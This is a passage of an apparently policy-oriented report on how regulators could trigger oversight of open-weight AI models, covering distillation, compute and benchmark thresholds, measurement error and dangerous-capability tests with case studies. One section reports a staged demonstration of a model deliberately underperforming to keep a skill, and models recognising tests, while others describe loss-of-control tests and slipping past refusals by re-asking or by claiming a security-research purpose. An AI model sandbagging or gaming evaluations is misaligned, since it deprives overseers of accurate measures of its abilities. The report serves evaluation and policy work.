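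Correcting every token requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which hosted services rarely provide. Developers who distil through a paid interface are therefore more likely to end up with brittle models than those who have the teacher's weights. The score of 2.6 comes from robustness tests that use subtly reworded language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Deniz and colleagues measure jailbreaks separately, so the score does not mean that the student complied with nearly every harmful request. A brittle model is unreliable for honest users, but an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until it works.

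### Counting the teacher

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models cover distillation. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic text that is not public, they should count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any text they discarded. They don't need to count the compute used to train the teacher model or to generate publicly available synthetic text, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

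For R1's students, this counts the compute used to generate the training text but leaves out the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, at two operations per active parameter for each token. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers out of ten, the total would have been only 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Training the teacher took over 10,000 times as much compute as generating the text that DeepSeek kept. One practical reason to leave the teacher out is that a developer who buys text from a hosted model cannot know how much compute went into that model.

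Some in the industry objected even to counting the text. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training run and can't isolate the compute behind the part they do use. The Commission's rule largely avoids that problem because developers have to count everything they generated, whether or not they used it. Dividing the compute for one private dataset among several models would still be awkward.

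Casper and colleagues would count a teacher model's compute, but they exempt models that are free to download. Someone who distilled R1 into an open Qwen model would therefore leave out the compute for both R1 and Qwen, and would report little more than the 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP used for the distillation.

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose covering a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. Another of their proposals would lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, on the grounds that distillation saves up to that much compute. The tenfold figure is rough, because their examples range from a set of students that needed 60 per cent less compute than undistilled models to one that needed one-fiftieth of the compute its teacher did, and some compare model sizes instead of compute.

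The table applies these ideas to two of R1's students. It puts R1's own training at 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, with 3.3 × 10^24 from V3 and the remaining fifth from post-training. Each student's total includes the compute used to train its base model, as the Commission's guidelines require.

| Rule | 32-billion Qwen student | 8-billion Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's guidelines, threshold of 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24, not covered | 7.2 × 10^23, not covered |
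| The same, with the teacher's training added | 7.6 × 10^24, not covered | 4.8 × 10^24, not covered |
| Student covered if its teacher exceeds 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Threshold lowered to 10^24 for distilled models | Covered | Not covered |

Counting the teacher makes no difference here because R1 was itself below the threshold. The rule that covers every student of a large model would restrict too much. It would apply to Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on GPT-4's output, and to many far weaker models that hobbyists have trained on text from hosted systems. Read literally, it might even cover V3, since its developer admits that the web pages it trained on contained answers from OpenAI's models. A workable version would have to set a minimum amount of teacher-written text and apply only to deliberate use.

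Enforcement is harder still, because a student's weights don't show where its training text came from. Even a model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have learned to do so from web pages. The useful evidence is in the student developer's private data files and the teacher's private request logs. If the teacher is open-weight and the distiller runs it on its own machines, no outside company has any logs. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a case in which a developer trains a large teacher, never releases it, and publishes only a student that falls below the threshold. Regulators would catch this only if they looked for unreleased models.

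## General benchmark scores

General benchmarks test the finished model, so they can catch distilled models that fall below size and compute thresholds.

### Writing a benchmark trigger

To use benchmark scores to trigger requirements, a regulator has to specify the benchmarks and testing conditions, choose a cut-off score and decide who runs the tests. A simple rule might require dangerous-capability tests before the release of any model that correctly answers at least 60 per cent of a particular set of 500 questions.

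Company policies are often vague about benchmark thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, quotes one that uses public tests of biology and hacking as a preliminary check before deeper evaluations. It gives that policy only 10 per cent for quantitative thresholds because the policy names no score that would trigger precautions.

The same model can get quite different scores under different test conditions. Reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they work before answering. On version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, GPT-5.2 scored 73 at extra-high effort and 67 at medium, according to the news site Aigazine. Tools such as web search can raise scores too. For an open release, the rule should specify the highest effort and allow tools, because anyone who downloads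 the weights can use both.

The format of an answer can change a score. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, describes a prompt whose answer template contained a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the grading software treated those answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading. It also ran every model at its highest effort, allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output per call and repeated each automated test three times. If a rule did not specify such choices, the developer would make them, and a developer who wants to avoid a restriction would prefer a low score.

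Free-form answers also need a judge, which is usually another language model. Reflection had three open-weight models judge the answers to its advanced biology questions, so other people can repeat the grading as long as copies of those models exist. Some of Artificial Analysis's tests use hosted models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges. If a rule relied on those tests, nobody could reproduce the scores once the companies retired the judges.

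The developer, or an evaluator it gives access to, would run the tests before release, and anyone with enough hardware could repeat them afterwards. Reflection ran the same biology tests on 12 other open models as on its own. The possibility of a rerun, with a penalty for false reports, would discourage a developer from making up a score, but a rerun would expose a made-up score too late to stop the release.

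### Composite indices

A single test covers only a few skills, so a regulator might prefer an index that combines many tests, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks carried out through a computer's command line, counts for 10 per cent, so a model that gains 20 points on it gains two points on the index. Another 5 per cent depends on how rarely a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. If a developer trained a model to guess 40 percentage points less often, the index would also rise by two points, although the model couldn't do anything new.

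The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The statistical model is the one behind the capability scores of Ho and colleagues. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of published and in-house results, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

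The table shows the effect of the slope for two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 145 | At ECI 150 | ECI points needed to go from 20 to 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% | About 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% | About 13 |

An index score would be awkward to write into law because a model's score can change when the model hasn't. Epoch AI refits the ECI to all its data as new results arrive, which can slightly shift the score of a model that nobody has retested, and it may also revise the anchors. The Intelligence Index changes more abruptly. GPT-5.5 scored 60 on version 4.0 at the end of May 2026, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, and 55 on version 4.1 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A law with a threshold of 58 would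 have covered GPT-5.5 in May but not in June. In August, scores rose slightly because Artificial Analysis had improved its grading.

A rule would therefore have to specify one version and keep it, even for a single test. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* includes HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, so the exam's name no longer identifies one set of questions.

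### How closely general ability follows dangerous ability

A general cut-off works only if models with higher general scores also tend to be more dangerous. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested part of this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They measured the general ability of 26 chat models using the weighted combination of scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks that varied most between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by general ability and by WMDP score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper prints such correlations as negative because it counts a low WMDP score as safer.

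| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These are strong correlations. Pairs of ordinary benchmarks in the same study had an average correlation of 0.675, although a composite usually correlates better than a single test. Training compute correlated about as strongly as general ability did, so the study gives no reason to prefer benchmarks to compute. However, it dates from July 2024, before reasoning training and distillation had weakened the link between ability and compute so much.

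The correlations are probably lower among the models that a regulator would have to tell apart. Ren and colleagues compared models ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any test would score Mixtral higher. Epoch AI, whose data show a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, similarly warns that correlations tend to be high when the models span many years and may be lower among models of similar age. Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between one measure of agent safety and MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20.

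Some models are much stronger in a dangerous field than their general scores suggest. Reflection's Beam came eighth of 13 open models on a test of general molecular biology but first on a test of knowledge about human pathogens. This uneven performance does not show that the model is dangerous, and Reflection judged that Beam added no material risk compared with similar open models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the software vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase its far more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is only part of an attack, and Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting flaws.

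Mythos Preview's own abilities were uneven. Epoch AI estimated that its cyber ability was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The general ECI could hardly have shown this, because it includes almost no cyber security tests. Epoch AI measured it with a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks, according to *Domain-specific ECI*.

General benchmark thresholds are harder to apply to specialised models. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that focusing on the most advanced general models can neglect harm from smaller tools built for one field. A model that predicts protein structures can't be scored on a language benchmark, so a general cut-off would never apply to it.

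Researchers don't know why general and dangerous abilities go together as much as they do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks correlated positively. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general component explained about half of the variation in a larger set of scores. It suggests that a single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or that developers may be working separately on many unrelated skills because customers want them all. Claude models scored high on a weaker second component because they were good at long computer tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's priorities, so it slightly favours the second explanation.

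If the second explanation is right, the correlation between general scores and dangerous ability depends on what developers choose to train. A developer could then use narrow training to give a model a dangerous skill while barely changing its general score.

### How a cut-off ages

Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions from many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 in the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* and reported a best score of 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the rise comes from tools, which Claude Fable 5.2 had and the 2025 models did not.

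A cut-off of 30 per cent would have looked very cautious to a developer in early 2025, when it was nearly four times the best score. By late 2026 it covered the leading models. Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks, so the cut-off would cover open models soon after.

As efficiency improves, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. A fixed score on the same test under the same conditions still represents roughly the same ability. However, it leads to more needless restrictions because more models exceed it every year, and many of them are no more capable than models people can already download.

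Benchmarks also saturate, which means the best models get so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years. The slopes in the table above give similar figures. Leading models gained about 20 ECI points in the roughly one year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At that pace, their scores would rise from 20 to 80 per cent in about eight months on ARC-AGI and 21 months on WeirdML.

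A regulator can still use a saturated test to enforce an old cut-off, such as 60 per cent. Raising the cut-off is harder, because the strongest models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them well. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first partly because both were near the maximum on many of the cyber tests used to compare them. The gap became visible only after researchers released harder tests.

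Keeping the same questions for years also makes contamination more likely. Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, have got into a model's training data, so it can recall answers instead of working them out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, and that developers can tune models to a test without improving the underlying ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this tuning than other developers.

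If crossing a release threshold only triggers more tests, an inflated score is less harmful than one that is too low, since it leads only to unnecessary tests of a weaker model. Inflation is a bigger problem if the threshold blocks release outright. Keeping the questions private would help, as Artificial Analysis does with a set of 657 tasks for one of its tests. But outsiders can't rerun a private test, and a regulator who sent the questions to a developer's own servers before release would risk revealing them. A regulator could keep a private set for official decisions and publish a similar one for everyone else. A large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would be a sign of contamination.

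### Measurement error near the cut-off

Suppose a model answers 310 of the 500 questions in the hypothetical rule correctly, for a score of 62 per cent. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the test could have asked, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) ≈ 0.022

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

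0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.022 ≈ 0.62 ± 0.043

The interval runs from 57.7 to 66.3 per cent. It includes the 60 per cent cut-off, so the test can't establish whether the model's true rate is above it. A model with a true rate of 62 per cent would score below 60 per cent on about one in six new sets of 500 questions.

The test would need 2,000 questions to halve the margin of error to about 2.1 points. Repeating the same questions reduces the margin less than adding new ones. On a test called GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at each of 100 tasks, or 500 attempts in total. If a model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest, the extra attempts add no information about how it would do on new tasks, and the margin for a score of 62 per cent would be 9.5 points. In practice, the margin will be between 4.3 and 9.5 points.

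Raman and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into thresholds to allow for uncertainty. One way would be to require dangerous-capability tests unless a model's whole confidence interval is below the cut-off. With 500 questions and a cut-off of 60 per cent, a model that scored 56 per cent would need testing because its interval reaches 60.4 per cent, while one that scored 55 per cent would not because its interval stops at 59.4 per cent.

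A regulator can also get more precision from the same number of questions by choosing a test whose questions are all about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level of difficulty, while a test with a wide mix covers a larger range less precisely. In the ECI formula, one extra point of capability raises a score near 50 per cent by about α/4, where α is the test's slope. That is 5.3 percentage points for ARC-AGI and 2 for WeirdML. If both tests had 500 questions, the margin of error would be about 0.8 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. The steeper test is better for enforcing a single cut-off, but the regulator would have to replace it sooner if the cut-off moved.

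### A better trigger than a bar

The best argument for general scores is that they measure ability regardless of how the developer produced it. A plain 6ND count puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro just below the EU's compute threshold. In June 2026, it and MiniMax M3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 44, and Kimi K2.6 scored 43. A cut-off of 40 would have sent all three for testing without the regulator needing to know anything about their training data, chips or teacher models. Once the weights are released, outsiders can also check the score on the exact model the developer published, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time.

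The best argument against general benchmark thresholds is that they penalise useful ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that the skills in biology, chemistry and coding that make models valuable also seem to make them dangerous. On the molecular biology test in Reflection's report, which covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, a score of 33 per cent is better than the median human expert's. All 13 open models scored at least 43 per cent, so a regulator that blocked releases for expert-level performance on that test would block every one of them.

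Making a model safer also does little to lower its general score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a technique that lowered models' WMDP scores while leaving most of their general ability intact. The paper cautions that a lower WMDP score doesn't prove the hazardous knowledge is gone. Even if it were, the general score would barely change. To get below the cut-off, a developer would have to make the model less useful or make it underperform on purpose. DeepSeek's withdrawn policy avoided this problem by not basing its risk levels on overall ranking, as the newspaper 新京报 reported.

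General scores also do not predict how a model will behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular ranking of general ability. This weak correlation matters less for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because users can retrain open-weight models to behave differently.

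These objections are serious when a general score is used as a bar, but much weaker when it is used to trigger dangerous-capability tests. A benchmark trigger would work best alongside a compute threshold, with testing required if a model exceeds either. Specialised biological models could still fall below both, so they would need a separate trigger based on tests in their field.

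## Dangerous-capability tests

Crossing a compute or benchmark threshold can trigger dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model has skills that could help someone cause severe harm. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, nearly every safety policy AI companies had published by April 2026 sets triggers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for offensive hacking.

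### What the tests measure

Biology tests are meant to find out whether a model could help someone obtain, grow or modify a dangerous pathogen. Many focus on tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers learn by experience and seldom write down. Cyber tests measure how well a model finds software flaws, turns them into working attacks (exploits) and moves through a network once inside.

Manipulation tests measure how much a conversation with a model changes what people believe or do. Loss-of-control tests cover the abilities a model would need to escape supervision, such as copying itself to other machines, deceiving the people who oversee it, or doing AI research unaided. Tests in 2025 sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. Most models reached yellow for persuasion, but only some reasoning models reached it for self-replication and deception, and none reached red. Manipulation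 test results seldom determine whether a model is released. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its release policy in April 2025.

### From questions to trials

The cheapest tests are sets of questions that specialists write and a computer can often grade. Protocol troubleshooting questions are harder, because the model must work out from a description or picture why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, has 322 such questions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent on the test.

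In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text, the flag. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used 285 of these challenges. It also used ExploitBench, which is built on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

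Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, are used to test whether a model can carry out an attack that takes many steps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

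The most expensive format is the controlled trial, often called an uplift trial. Researchers randomly divide people into a group that can use the model and a group that can't, give both the same task, and compare the results.

| Format | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert question set | The model answers specialists' questions | Putting the knowledge to use |
| Protocol troubleshooting | The model diagnoses a failed experiment | Materials, equipment and manual skill |
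| Capture-the-flag | The model breaks into one vulnerable program | Choosing a target and combining several attacks |
| Simulated network | The model attacks a chain of machines | Usually, defenders who notice and respond |
| Controlled trial | People attempt a task with or without the model | Determined attackers, and models released since |

### From a score to "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in biology if it gives a novice with some basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model is High in cyber security if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which it could do by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation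 of flaws that matter in practice.

Neither definition contains a score. Before o3's 44 per cent on virology questions can support a finding of High, someone has to decide whether a model that diagnoses failed experiments well would also enable a novice to complete them. That depends on what the novice already knows, how much time and money they have, and whether they can get the materials. The same score could therefore be alarming if the user is a small, well-funded group but nearly irrelevant if it is a teenager working alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that developers write down six attributes of the attacker they have in mind before testing, because most leave these assumptions vague.

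Estimating the expected harm from a model that meets the definition requires a second judgement, about how many people would try to misuse it, how many would succeed and how many others would suffer. OpenAI's definition doesn't include any of these numbers. Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can contain a tolerance for risk without stating it. Whoever chose "novice" instead of "expert" had already decided, at least roughly, how much risk was acceptable.

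At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A developer can deploy a hosted model rated High only with adequate safeguards in place. The usual safeguards don't come with downloaded weights, so the same rating nearly rules out an open-weight release unless the developer can remove the dangerous ability from the model itself.

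Developers of open-weight models have also started to act on the results of cyber-capability tests, though less strictly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay is useful if further tests might change the decision to release the weights, but much less useful if it only gives the developer time to add controls that users can remove.

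### Why low scores are more informative

Most tests in the table are easier to pass than the harm they stand for is to cause. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, equipment, practice and luck. A model that lacks the knowledge can't be much help, but the other obstacles remain even if a model can supply it. A low score is therefore better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, if the score reflects what the model can really do.

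Suppose a regulator tests 100 models for a skill that a model must have to be dangerous. Ten of the models are dangerous, and half of the 90 harmless ones also have the skill. If the tests reveal every model's full ability, 55 models score high, but only 10 of those (18 per cent) are dangerous. All 45 models that score low are harmless.

Now suppose the testers fail to draw out the skill in one of every five models that have it. Then 56 models score low, and two of them are dangerous. The chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous is still only 3.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before testing, but a fifth of the dangerous models pass the test.

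David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Quebec institute Mila, seems to hold the opposite view. Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*). The disagreement is mostly about measurement. A test result establishes only a minimum for what a model can do, and Krueger doubts that anyone can establish the maximum. Krueger's other point, that tests can show danger, is most convincing for tests that closely resemble the harm. A model demonstrates a dangerous skill by taking over a realistic network unaided, but not by doing well on a virology quiz.

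Low scores are also becoming rare. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out its next capability level might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

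### What makes a low score misleading

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and small choices can change the scores. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt supplied by its developer for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. AISI didn't try to optimise its set-up for the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with one goal and plenty of time may put in more effort than the testers, and can also train the model further.

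The number of attempts matters too. If a model completes an attack in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that ten runs all fail is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so a ten-run test would miss the ability more often than not. Somebody who made 50 attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that one long run on its range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so 50 runs would cost about $2,300 or $60. Against a real company, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

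Testers can also mistake a refusal for an inability. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them, although it was generally very capable at such questions. That score doesn't measure what users could get from an open-weight model, because they can remove the refusals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. It is sounder to test a version that doesn't refuse. For its ability tests, CAISI turned off the external filters around the closed models but didn't remove any model's refusal training, so some of its scores may still be too low.

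The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In 2024 the safety lab Apollo Research showed that a model can underperform on purpose. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and a document stating that a high score would lead to its arithmetic skill being removed. The model got 34 per cent right, compared with 99 per cent when the document gave it a reason to do well.

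This staged demonstration, which included a strong hint, shows that testers can't assume a model is performing as well as it can. It doesn't establish that models hide dangerous skills in ordinary evaluations. Underperformance is easier to detect when the expected score is known, as it is for multiplication, but nobody knows in advance how well a new model should be able to exploit software. Testers can read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or compare its results with those on similar tasks that look like ordinary work, but neither method is conclusive.

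### GLM-5.2 under four sets of tests

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. These refusals slightly complicate the comparison, because they hid some of the ability the test was meant to measure.

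In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. An attacker who describes the work as security research may therefore not need to remove the model's refusals. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

On ability, CAISI's figures show how much the choice of test matters. All scores are percentages.

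| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (general science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored within two points of Mythos Preview on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but reached well under half as many milestones on ExploitBench. A release rule based on GPQA Diamond would have treated the two models the same. CAISI judged from the combined cyber results that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

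AISI reached the same conclusion with 70 short cyber tasks, allowing the model five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones requiring more than ten years of experience. Only eight were at the highest level, so each one moves that level's score by 12.5 points. GLM-5.2 did less well on The Last Ones, getting only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

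*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found a bigger difference between formats. GLM-5.2 did best on bounded technical tasks, including three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of plan when the first approach failed. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, although it often completed the early stages. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on these scenarios. A developer who used only the bounded tasks would conclude that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, while one who used only the multi-stage scenarios might clear it for release. Success on bounded tasks deserves weight even when an open-weight model fails the multi-stage scenarios, because a skilled person can supply the planning that the model lacks.

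The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI's biology set measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right, so a confident but useless answer would count as fully compliant. AISI tested only cyber ability and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else.

All these results came after the weights were public. The Next Web notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so there was no stated threshold to compare the results with.

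### Newer government results

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows that governments can test an open-weight model before its weights are published. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

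K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent two weeks earlier, so two measurements of the same model differed by about a third of the gap between K3 and GLM-5.2. K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20.

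On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. More importantly, K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs. Without that run, its average would have been about 15. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. A 10 per cent success rate might be reassuring for a closed model, but anyone can run an open-weight model as often as they like, so repeated attempts would probably succeed eventually.

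Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is stronger. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that the company had reduced the model's offensive cyber ability. Moonshot published the weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new ranges with stronger security measures than The Last Ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

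The two announcements are compatible, since K3.1 Pro might have been even better at hacking before Moonshot intervened. But the developer's statement describes a change, and a release decision depends on the ability that remains. (Open models still trail closed ones, by six to seven months in the case of GLM-5.3, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.)

### What happens when people use the models

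Controlled trials come closest to measuring the help that OpenAI's definition of High describes. Three trials from 2025 and 2026 had different results, mainly because they assigned participants different tasks.

Anthropic ran a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had the model scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model gave a dangerous level of help, and released it with stronger safeguards.

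Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio published a second trial in early 2026, in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

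In the third trial, held in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models and the rest had only the internet. Four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

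The results of the written trials match the question-based scores, but those of the laboratory trial mostly don't. Models that outscored virologists on written questions did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. There were hints of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to show whether models slightly reduced the chance of success or doubled it.

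### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Critics can cite the laboratory trial as evidence that question sets measure the easy part of the problem. They can make a similar argument about cyber ranges. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that one range, The Last Ones, has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers deliberately included.

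The biology trial tested mid-2025 models. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the open models of late 2026 are stronger than anything the participants used. The participants were also novices, whereas an attacker who already has laboratory skills might lack only the specialised knowledge that the question sets measure. These are good reasons not to treat the trial as proof of safety, but they are not evidence of danger. Only a new trial with current models and more people could provide that evidence.

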